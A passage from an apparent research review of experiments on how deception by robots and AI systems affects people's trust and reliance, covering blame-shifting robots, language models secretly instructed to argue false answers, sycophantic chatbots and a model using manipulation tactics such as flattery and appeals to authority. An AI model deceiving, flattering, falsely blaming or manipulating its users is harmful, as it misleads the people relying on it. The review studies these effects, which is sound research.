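These large drops are weak evidence about reliance. Ullman and colleagues calculated trustworthiness by averaging ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, and a player who cheats is unfair and dishonest almost by definition. The viewers also had nothing at stake and no decision to make.

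### Deception that is hard to see

The cheating in those games was easy to see, but Vázquez, May and colleagues (2011) tried to hide their robot's cheating in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*. The robot decided who had won each round of a whack-a-mole game. In its deceptive mode, it awarded the round to whichever player had lost most often among those who had reacted within half a second, or within a full second in another version. The researchers hoped that closer scores would keep people playing longer.

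The 24 students found it hard to tell the robot referee's honest mode from its deceptive one, but their trust fell when the deceptive mode came second and rose when the honest mode did. They may have noticed that something had changed without knowing what. More suspicious students also tended to think the robot was malfunctioning. When the students learned that the referee had been lying, they were no less willing to play again. However, the lies had done them little harm and had helped whoever was losing.

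Suspicion can reduce trust even when there is no deception. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of displays that vehicles use to communicate with people nearby, reports that participants who had been warned that the display might deceive them trusted it less than those who had not been warned, whether or not it deceived them.

A robot can also deceive without words, by moving as if to do something else. Anca Dragan and colleagues (2015) had a robot arm start towards one target and then switch to another. They asked 120 people where they thought the arm was going, and tested 51 people over repeated attempts. Viewers learned to see through the exaggerated feint, but a mixture of honest and misleading movements stayed hard to predict. These two experiments measured only whether the movement fooled people. A third, with 12 people, measured trust, which fell after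 the deceptive movements. In a study by Ali Ayub and colleagues (2021), the 60 participants also trusted a deceptively moving robot less, but thought it more intelligent and entertaining.

Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) tested playful deception in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*. Their robot copied street vendors who pretend to hand over an ice cream and then pull it away. It gave each participant a toy cone twice, once directly and once after a series of tricks. In data from 90 people, the tricks made the robot more enjoyable and raised its ratings for competence, but lowered trust and perceived safety.

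Trust fell even though the participants could see the trick and always got the cone in the end. But part of the trust scale measured reliability, and a robot that repeatedly snatches a cone away is less reliable. The lower ratings may mean only that people had learned what to expect from it.

### Wrong advice and lost winnings

Deception is especially hard to separate from error when a robot gives bad advice. Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi (2023) had a robot suggest cards to 37 people in a memory game. When its suggestions were deliberately wrong, participants rated it less reliable and had less faith in its abilities. Wrong suggestions were also associated with less willingness to accept later ones. This is one of the few robot experiments to measure reliance.

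In this game, players soon learn whether a suggestion was right by turning over the card, but they have no similar way to learn whether the robot knew the right answer. The wrong suggestions helped neither the robot nor the player, so there was no obvious motive for a lie. A robot with a poor memory might have lost just as much trust. The experiment shows that people rely less on a robot that gives bad advice, but not whether deception reduces their reliance further.

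Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, in *Scammed By Robots*, describe an experiment in which people did see a motive for a robot's bad advice. The 48 participants bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. One lamp-like robot acted as the dealer and won when they lost, while another advised them which card to choose. For half the participants, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so they lost all their winnings. The two robots then turned to each other and made the same cheerful movement.

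In interviews, 18 of the 24 people who lost brought up the robots' intentions; 16 said the adviser had conspired with the dealer, and only two thought it had made a mistake. The group that lost also rated the adviser as less competent and slightly less warm. Their attitudes to robots in general were worse too, and some said they would trust robots less in future. One wrong tip after nine good ones had apparently worsened their view of other robots as well as the adviser, at least for the time being.

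The design cannot show how much of this came from the apparent betrayal, because the people who thought the robots had cheated them had also just lost everything, while the comparison group had won every time it followed the advice. Heimann Saadon and colleagues could have separated the effect of the apparent betrayal from the effect of losing by adding a group that lost the final round without seeing the robots celebrate. If most of that group had called the tip a mistake, the difference between the two losing groups would have been a good estimate of the effect of suspecting a scam.

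### Robots that blame their partners

A robot that falsely blames its partner for a failure both lies to the partner and insults them, and either the lie or the insult could reduce trust. The distinction matters for AI systems because they can also make false excuses that blame nobody.

Early experiments on blame focused on whom the robot blamed. Groom and colleagues in 2010, and Kaniarasu and Steinfeld in 2014, compared robots that blamed themselves, their human partner or the whole team. People liked the self-blaming robot best and thought the one that blamed them was less competent. Later papers disagree about the effect on trust. Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp, in *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, report that trust did not differ significantly between the three kinds of blame, all of which lowered it. But van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021),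 in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, cite the 2014 experiment as evidence that people trust a robot more when it admits its mistakes.

In 2017, Luc Wijnen, Joost Coenen and Beata Grzyb tested a robot that lied by denying its own mistake and blaming the person working with it. The 14 participants, aged 18 to 30, rated the robot as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible when it shifted the blame, but no less intelligent or humanlike. The lie seems to have lowered their opinion of its character but not of its abilities.

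The participants also played a trust game with the robot, and gave it significantly fewer tokens after it had blamed them. This change in behavior supports the ratings. As in other trust games, though, some of the drop may reflect annoyance rather than lower expectations of the robot.

The researchers compared pairs of scores from the same 14 people. A study of this kind has about an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations and will usually miss a small one, so the unchanged intelligence ratings are weak evidence that blame shifting does not affect perceived competence. Small studies that do find a significant difference also tend to overestimate its size. The result makes it plausible that blame shifting reduces reliance, but gives little idea of how much.

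What a blaming robot is compared with also matters. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. Some robots carried on as if nothing had happened. Others said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix it if necessary. A third kind named the fault, apologised and corrected it where there was something to correct.

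People rated both kinds of robot that acknowledged the failure above the one that ignored it. The vague acknowledgement helped even though the robot left any repairs to the person. None of these robots lied, but the result supports the idea that admitting a fault itself earns some trust. A robot that denies its fault should therefore be compared with a silent robot as well as with one that admits fault.

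### True and false accusations

Van der Hoorn and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the lie from the effect of the insult. They had 60 students play a game with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Each student and Pepper took turns counting the objects in ten pictures. The students believed they were competing against other teams for a chance to win a gift card, but their team always came sixth.

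A screen then showed the two players' individual scores. For half the students, Pepper had done worse, and for the other half, the student had. Pepper said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". This made four groups of 15, in which Pepper blamed either itself or the student, either correctly or wrongly.

In a second game, the students had to decide whether black or white covered more of a picture. Pepper disagreed with them on four of the five pictures, and the researchers counted how often they switched to its answer. Afterwards, the students rated the robot. The table shows how much of the variation between students each factor explained:

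| Outcome | Whom the robot blamed | Whether the blame was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the robot's answer | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Trust in its performance | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Trust in its character | 13.5% (significant) | 0.9% |
| Friendliness | 26.2% (significant) | 0.4% |
| Willingness to work with it again | 10.8% (significant) | 3.0% |

Students who heard the robot, Pepper, blame itself trusted its character more, found it friendlier and were more willing to work with it again. Whether the blame was correct did not significantly affect any of these measures. Nearly everyone Pepper blamed reacted indignantly, including those who had done worse. Pepper seemed friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, though that pattern narrowly missed statistical significance.

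People seemed to mind the accusation but not whether it was false. However, the average effect of correctness could hide two opposite effects. A robot that wrongly takes the blame is being generous, like the kind liars in Levine and Schweitzer's coin game, and might gain trust, while one that wrongly blames its partner is being unfair and might lose it. The researchers tested whether these effects were cancelling out and found no sign of it in trust in the robot's character. But with 15 people in each group, they could reliably have detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more between a true accusation and a false one.

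The students may also not have thought Pepper was lying. Van der Hoorn and colleagues describe the false accusation as a lie because the scores on the screen contradicted it, but the students could just as easily have thought the robot had misread the scores. The researchers did not ask the students how they interpreted the accusation, and they suggest that a wrong accusation may even have been funny in a game with so little at stake.

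The effect on reliance is less clear than the effect on ratings. Students switched to Pepper's answer somewhat more often when it had blamed itself, but the difference was not significant. Some believed its sensors could count the objects or measure the colours, which would have been a good reason to follow its answers even when it was rude. Others said they had tried to balance their own answers with the robot's, so they switched partly out of fairness or politeness.

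### Blame that the user cannot check

Pepper's partners could compare the accusation with the scores. In Buchholz and colleagues' experiment, it was much harder to tell who was at fault. The 36 participants played a Tetris-like game with Sam, an on-screen animated character. They had to fill enough lines to enter a top-ten list, but the researchers had made this impossible. Sam also kept choosing an awkward U-shaped block, which made lines difficult to complete.

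With half the participants, Sam criticised its own moves during the game. At the end, it said that it was "somehow responsible" for the failure, explained that a virus had stopped it from concentrating, apologised and promised that this would not happen again. With the other half, Sam criticised the participant's moves and, at the end, told them that the loss was their fault.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the self-blaming Sam's trustworthiness at 3.81 and the accusing Sam's at 2.55. They were also much keener to play again with the self-blaming version (4.00 against 2.33), but rated the two versions about equally competent. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked directly how much trust they felt after the game.

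The researchers measured trust through behaviour by giving each participant four coins to keep or pass to Sam, with every coin passed doubling in value. The published averages are 3.47 coins passed to the self-blaming Sam and 2.50 to the accusing one. The reported spread around 3.47 is too wide for a scale that ends at four, so the researchers may have recorded zero coins as 1, which would make the true averages about 2.5 and 1.5. Either way, the self-blaming Sam received about one coin more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

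This experiment cannot show whether the false blame itself reduced trust, because the two versions of Sam differed in several ways at once. One accused the participant, while the other apologised, made a promise and offered an excuse. The excuse also shifted blame, since it attributed Sam's poor play to a virus that did not exist, yet people rated this version as more trustworthy. An agent may be able to shift some of the blame without losing much trust if it accepts part of the responsibility and accuses nobody present.

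Some participants also seem to have accepted the blame. About half held both players responsible, and 71% of the rest agreed with Sam about whose fault it was. Those Sam blamed felt more ashamed and more annoyed. A false accusation may therefore persuade a person and still make them dislike the accuser, which would be an unusual case of a successful lie that lowers trust.

### Objecting to the lie or to the accusation

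The two explanations make different predictions, and a single experiment could test them. Participants would work with a robot that sometimes failed and sometimes watched them fail. After each failure, it would either say nothing or make one of the statements below. Comparing each statement with silence after the same failure would keep the bad outcome constant:

| What the robot says | If people mind only the falsehood | If people mind only the accusation |
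|---|---|---|
| Correctly blames the participant | No loss of trust | Loss of trust |
| Falsely blames the participant | Loss of trust | Loss of trust |
| Falsely blames itself | Loss of trust | No loss of trust |
| Falsely blames another machine | Loss of trust | No loss of trust |

Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested the first three statements, though without a silent robot for comparison, and participants' ratings fit the last column better. No participant in these experiments heard a robot falsely blame another machine. That case would be the most informative because the robot tells a self-serving lie but doesn't accuse the participant. It is also the closest to the spreadsheet example, in which the assistant blames a file.

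As in an advice-taking task, participants would have to learn that the robot had the correct information when it spoke. The experiment would also need a task in which deciding whether to rely on the robot involved a cost, such as having to pay to check its next answer. Detecting a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people per group, or 320 in total if each person heard only one of the four statements or silence.

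If people mind only the accusation, a machine could protect its reputation by blaming something without feelings. Existing studies make this plausible, but they are too small, and their stakes too low, to establish it.

### When several AI systems could be at fault

Blaming another machine is easier when a person works with several. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who commanded one side in a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to send to attack. The players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected what happened next.

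Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but their changes often had little to do with the real cause of the failure. They had trouble identifying which decisions had caused it and tended to blame one of the two advisers. An adviser could therefore lose influence because of a failure that was not its fault, while the one responsible kept the player's confidence.

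Neither adviser lied or assigned blame, so the experiment does not show that people would believe a false accusation, but it does suggest that they would have difficulty recognising one. Suppose the attack adviser caused a defeat and then claimed that the defence adviser had held back too many aircraft. A player who could not trace the cause would have little reason to doubt this and might start ignoring the defence adviser, so the lie would reduce reliance on a different AI system from the one that lied.

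People may be less likely to believe an AI that falsely blames its user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts, a method the user had not asked for. Readers blamed the AI more than the user, with average ratings of 78.4 and 45. But they knew from the story exactly what the AI had done, whereas the players in the naval game had to work out the cause themselves.

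## Conversations with language models that give false advice

The robots in those experiments mostly made short statements that people could accept or ignore. A language model can argue for a falsehood at length, answer objections to it, and argue for another one in the next conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop following a language model's advice when it is repeatedly false.

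### Five questions and an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a jar is half full on day 5 or day 9 if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10 (the answer is day 9). Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions were deliberately tricky, and people got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

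Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". This was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. The consent form mentioned that the study involved some deception, and the participants' instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct. Participants had up to five minutes for each conversation and then answered the question again. In the first experiment they then saw the correct answer.

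The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer all four times, a mixed adviser did so twice, and an unhelpful adviser never did. Every adviser agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants could not judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them.

The fifth conversation tested how much the adviser's record influenced participants. The adviser always disagreed with the participant. Participants had originally been right about half the time, so even a helpful adviser argued for a falsehood in about half of these conversations.

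Jones and colleagues measured persuader success, the share of participants who ended up choosing the adviser's answer, and confidence change, how far a participant's confidence moved towards that answer. They scored confidence from −100 (certain that the adviser is wrong) to +100 (certain that the adviser is right) and halved the distance moved. If the adviser recommends day 9, a participant who goes from 20% sure of day 5 to 60% sure of day 9 has moved 80 points, from −20 to +60, which counts as a confidence change of 40 points.

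Some people would change their answer without any persuasion, especially if they had been guessing. For a participant with initial confidence c, written as a number between 0 and 1, the researchers put the probability of switching by chance at

(1 − c)/2

The probability of switching by chance ranges from zero for someone who is certain to 50% for someone with no idea. In the first experiment, each participant's final question was one they felt unsure about. Their average confidence was 21%, which gives a chance baseline of about 40%.

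### When people see the correct answers

The first experiment had 123 undergraduates, who saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the final conversation, the adviser's record made a large difference:

| Adviser's record | Switched to its answer | Average confidence change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% | 48 points |
| Mixed | 80% | 30 points |
| Unhelpful | 61% | 19 points |

With about 40 people in each group, only the gap between the helpful and unhelpful advisers was statistically clear on both measures.

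The 61% figure is the most surprising, because these participants had just seen the adviser argue for four wrong answers out of four, and most of them still accepted its answer over their own. They felt unsure about the final question, so they had little else to rely on. In the fourth conversation, on a question they had felt very sure about, the unhelpful adviser persuaded only 35% of the people it disagreed with, down from 56% in the first. A bad record seems to reduce an adviser's influence more when people already have a firm opinion.

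A good record also made participants more likely to accept a later falsehood. When the helpful adviser argued for a wrong answer in the final conversation, 23 of 24 participants accepted it. In Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, a lie brought an early gain and a later loss. An AI system that is honest for a while and then lies could do better, at least until someone corrects the lie.

### When nobody tells them

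The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, but did not show them the correct answers. The adviser's record no longer affected how many participants it persuaded in the final conversation. The helpful adviser persuaded 90%, the mixed adviser 88% and the unhelpful adviser 89%.

All three figures are close to the 95% that the helpful adviser achieved in the first experiment. People mostly trusted the adviser from the start and withdrew that trust only when they saw it fail, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. If people do trust a system from the start, a lie that nobody exposes does little to reduce their trust, because the system never had to earn it.

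Participants did not accept all of the false advice. In the first four conversations, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 53% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 83% for the helpful one. This gap was present in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, so people were probably reacting to the arguments themselves. But the students who had resisted those falsehoods were as easy to persuade in the final conversation as everyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

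They were a little more suspicious in their ratings than in their behaviour. On a seven-point scale for how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave the helpful adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0.

Everyday users might do better than the students. Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people can judge the quality of advice without feedback, partly by checking it against what they already know. The students could hardly do this, because about half of the answers they felt surest of were wrong, and the adviser agreed with half of them. Someone who knows roughly what their company spends in a year has a better chance of noticing an absurd total. But people often ask a language model about something because they don't know much about it.

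### Talking people out of what they know

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them might have differed. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. They also made the adviser's job much harder by having it always argue for the wrong answer to the final question, which was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chance baseline was only about 3%.

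Some students had a conversation. Others saw only a one-line hint, a message from the AI assistant that named its answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer for the false one:

| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

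The adviser's record again mattered only when people saw the correct answers. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded slightly more people than the helpful one, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The abstract's figures of 67% against 21%, and 48% against 38%, can mislead because they come from the two conversation rows above and are not averages across the experiments. They are lower than the figures from the first two experiments because these students were confident and right, whereas the earlier ones were mostly unsure. The unhelpful adviser's success rate with feedback was 61% in one experiment and 21% in the other, and it probably varies with how much people think they know.

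Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but an adviser's record affected both. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two in how strongly the record mattered, though the results for confidence gave some indication that it mattered more in conversations. They take this as a sign that people were learning how well the adviser's answers predicted the truth, and not necessarily forming a view of its character.

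Conversation may also help people catch a falsehood if they already know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments and compared true and false arguments from advisers whose record could not have influenced the result. For participants who began 50% confident, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. For those who began 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Some falsehoods were hard to defend. When the model had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

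### People as advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 (a later OpenAI model) or another participant. The researchers gave both the model and the human advisers an answer to argue for. All 263 people receiving advice saw the correct answers, and their adviser had either a helpful or a mixed record. The final question was one they had felt confident about, whether or not they were right.

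| Adviser | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 55% |
| Another person | 51% | 45% |

Two wrong answers out of four cost the model 35 points and the human adviser 6, a difference too small to be reliable. (The abstract gives 83% for models and 65% for people. Those figures cover all five conversations, including the ones in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.)

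Even the human advisers with a perfect record persuaded only about half of their partners, so human advisers had little trust to lose. The results therefore may not mean that people forgive each other's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have explained even correct answers badly, which would have kept them from benefiting when they were right. Alternatively, people may expect machines to behave consistently, and so treat a machine's past performance as a better guide to its next answer.

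The human advisers also provide the closest comparison in the four experiments between a lie and an honest error. They had answered the questions before giving advice, so some argued for a false answer they had chosen themselves, while others argued for one they had rejected. In the final conversation, advisers who had chosen the false answer persuaded 43% of their partners, and those who had rejected it persuaded 26%. People may be less convincing when they know they are saying something false, though the evidence for this is borderline. GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people when it argued for a false answer, so it did not seem to be much hindered by whatever makes lying hard for people.

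This comparison is about how convincing a lie is at the time. It does not show what happens to trust afterwards.

### Mistaken or misleading

After the conversations, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for wrong answers. These are the average ratings from the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7:

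| Adviser's record | Said incorrect things often | Made errors | Had instructions to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Mixed | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Unhelpful | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Participants could tell that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but they thought an honest mistake and a deliberate attempt to mislead them were about equally likely explanations, although all of its wrong answers came from its instructions. Feedback helped them notice false statements, but not decide whether those statements were lies.

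Their behaviour fits this uncertainty. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that always lies is useful, because the other answer must be right. Participants who had decided that the adviser always lied should therefore have become more sure of their own answer when it disagreed with them. On average, after four wrong answers and four corrections, participants instead shifted their confidence towards the unhelpful adviser, by 19 points in the first experiment and 24 in the third. Some may have realised it was lying, but the typical participant seems to have treated it as a poor source of information rather than as an opponent.

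The experiments show that people learn how accurate an adviser is when they get feedback. They do not show that lying reduces an adviser's influence more than honest mistakes do. In the first experiment, the unhelpful adviser was 34 points less persuasive than the helpful one, but an adviser that was wrong just as often through ignorance might have been equally unpersuasive.

To isolate the penalty for deception, researchers would need to add an adviser that gives the same wrong answers by mistake. The one-line hints would suit this because a hint reads the same whether it is a lie or an error, while the arguments in a conversation could differ. After each question, everyone would see the correct answer. One group would also learn that the adviser's notes had contained the wrong answer. Another would learn that the notes had been correct but the adviser had recommended the wrong answer. A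 third would learn nothing about the notes.

Any gap between the first two groups on the final question would be the effect of the lie. The third group would show which explanation people assume when they aren't given one. If 61% of people followed the mistaken adviser and 45% followed the liar, the researchers would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should use questions that people feel unsure about, because few confident people followed an unreliable hint, and a further drop would be hard to detect.

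They should also pay people for correct answers. Jones and colleagues did not, so following bad advice cost their participants nothing.

### Deception that goes unnoticed

Other studies have looked at what people believe or do while the deception is still working. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,192 people who each judged 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. They rated how true each statement seemed on a five-point scale, read feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Half of the participants saw only a label of "true" or "false", while the others also read an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the feedback each person saw was deceptive.

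One false headline said Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive feedback called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour.

A deceptive label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no less affected. Explanations that did not logically support the label were less convincing when the headline was false.

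This is good evidence that an AI system can mislead people while they are using it, but we can't learn much from it about whether they trust the system less afterwards. Danry and colleagues measured trust only once, after the task, to see whether more trusting people were easier to deceive. More trusting people were easier to deceive when the system gave only a label, but this was not clear when it added an explanation. Everyone had seen both honest and deceptive feedback, so there was no comparison group that had used an honest system.

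*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examined the role AI could play in romance scams and measured participants' trust. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. At the end of the week, before learning that one was an AI, participants reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human partner. The difference was clearest in emotional trust. Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

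Participants also relied on the AI more. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. They sent the AI most of their messages. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked it out. Some had briefly wondered during the week whether it was an AI, but nearly all of them had decided it was a person.

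The AI's false identity clearly did not prevent people from trusting it, but it is unclear whether it increased their trust. The AI and the human partner recommended different apps, and participants described the AI as warm, attentive and interested in them, which could have won their trust even if they had known it was an AI. The human partners were also following a plan to gain participants' trust, so the study did not compare a deceptive partner with an honest one. Testing an AI that behaved the same way but said it was an AI would show how much the concealment contributed.

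People sometimes follow a system's advice even when they have noticed that something is wrong. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), 15 people tested a cybersecurity chatbot that gave bad advice. Eight followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The sample was small, and participants may have complied partly because a researcher had asked them to test the product.

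### Flattery and trust

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or honest criticism. Some sycophancy is not deceptive, such as politely finding something to like in a dull essay. But a system that tells people their wrong answers are right, because its training or instructions favour agreement, gives them false beliefs by design. Flattery is also a useful test because it may raise trust if people enjoy it and lower trust if they see through it.

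*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that flattery from a chatbot lowered users' trust in it. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a flattering version that agreed with whatever they said. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but not on the other two. In the standard group, 94% used the chatbot and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 58% in the flattery group. Trust ratings rose in the standard group and fell in the flattery group.

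Carro also showed the correct answers to half of each group, to find out whether people objected to the flattery or only to being wrong. Among users of the flattering chatbot, rated trust fell significantly only in the half that saw the answers, which resembles Jones and colleagues' result. But most of the drop in use happened whether or not people saw the answers, since 16 of the 29 people who kept following the flattering chatbot had not seen them and 13 had. Even among the 16 who had not seen the answers, nearly all said afterwards that the chatbot was neither reliable nor accurate, and three-quarters said this was because it kept agreeing with them.

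Participants could tell that the chatbot was flattering them because the flattery was very obvious, as Carro acknowledges. Many attributed it to the special prompt or version they had been asked to use, and said they would happily go back to the ordinary one. The study has other problems. Carro excluded 70 people, some of them because the flattering chatbot had sometimes given accurate answers. And following a chatbot that agrees with you means keeping your own answer, so the 58% may mostly reflect how many people asked it.

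Later studies, which used subtler flattery and questions with no correct answer, have found the reverse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on 804 people who read an AI's verdict on an imaginary dispute and another 800 who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a language model. One version of the AI took the user's side, and the other did not. People trusted the version that took their side 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

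Participants placed more trust in both the integrity and the competence of the flattering model. They described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as the other model. Discussing a real conflict with the flattering model also made participants feel more in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though, because the other model in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have trusted the flattering model no more than they would trust an ordinary one, and just disliked being criticised.

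In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 and in the accuracy-first version at 3.73. They trusted the sycophantic versions about as much as the ordinary one.

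In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. The participants never saw these tests and had no way to find out which version would keep its correct answers when challenged, so they did not knowingly choose an inaccurate assistant.

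The results of the three studies are easier to reconcile once the comparisons are side by side:

| Study | What people discussed | Compared with | Trust in the flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Facts | An ordinary chatbot | Lower |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A model that took the other side | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | An ordinary model | About the same |

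Flattery lowered trust when it was blatant and the questions had right answers. Elsewhere it did not, and the less agreeable assistant lost trust instead. This may be partly because ordinary models already flatter people a good deal. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the model without special instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would have agreed about half the time. Tone may also have affected their results, because an assistant that puts accuracy first may seem cold as well as disagreeable, and they did not vary tone and agreeableness separately. Cheng and colleagues did so in the imaginary disputes, and found that a friendlier style had a modest effect of its own on people's trust in the AI's morals.

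Flattery may make a false argument more persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, the odds that the model persuaded someone who disagreed with it were about two and a half times as high when its first message complimented them. The researchers did not control when the model used flattery, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of person it was talking to.

Cheng and colleagues expect that people would lose trust in a model if they could see that it was flattering them, as they would in a friend whose praise turned out to be insincere. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) provides some support for this, as participants rated an AI system's advice as less accurate and less helpful after researchers explained how the experiment had deceived them.

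## What happens when the deception is revealed

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested whether live warnings can protect people from an AI system that is manipulating them. About half of the participants learned of the deception during the conversation and the rest only afterwards, so the experiment also shows how people judge a system once they know it has deceived them.

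### Notices during the conversation

The 488 participants first rated how true they found eight statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent seven to ten messages about it to a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model had secret instructions to steer them towards believing the statement they doubted. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, but no more than one per reply, and it backed off when someone resisted.

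After the model's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used a tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative wording and explained the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 people talked to the same model without notices.

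People without notices moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's aim. Those with notices moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

Even the remaining 3.3 points may not be the result of manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) describes the earlier study of 1,035 people from which Smith and colleagues adapted their model. People who talked to a manipulative assistant with a harmful aim moved about 10 points towards that aim, while those who talked to a neutral assistant that knew nothing about them moved 3.45. The two studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the notices removed most of the model's influence.

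The notices also changed what people thought of the model and its advice. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual ratings:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without notices | With notices | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
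| It is sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 |
| Its advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 | −0.68 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

This is good evidence about the effect of revealing a deception, because participants were randomly assigned to see the notices or not, and both groups interacted with the same manipulative model.

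### Why opinions fell further than willingness to act

People's opinion of the model's ethics fell more than their willingness to act on its advice. Smith and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, but it is probably real, because with groups this large each value of d is uncertain by only about 0.2 either way.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. The notices described the chatbot as manipulative, so people could rate it as unethical with little thought, but they gave no guidance on what to do with its advice. The reliance question was also easy to agree with, because a person could reject most of the advice and still plan to act on "at least some" of it.

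The gap also makes sense if people rely on an adviser for its ability as well as its integrity. Perceived capability fell by 0.52, the same amount as willingness to act. People can also judge advice on its merits, and can see that a tip about working hours is sensible even if they consider its source dishonest. When they can't assess the advice themselves, as with a medical diagnosis, they have more reason to go by their opinion of the adviser.

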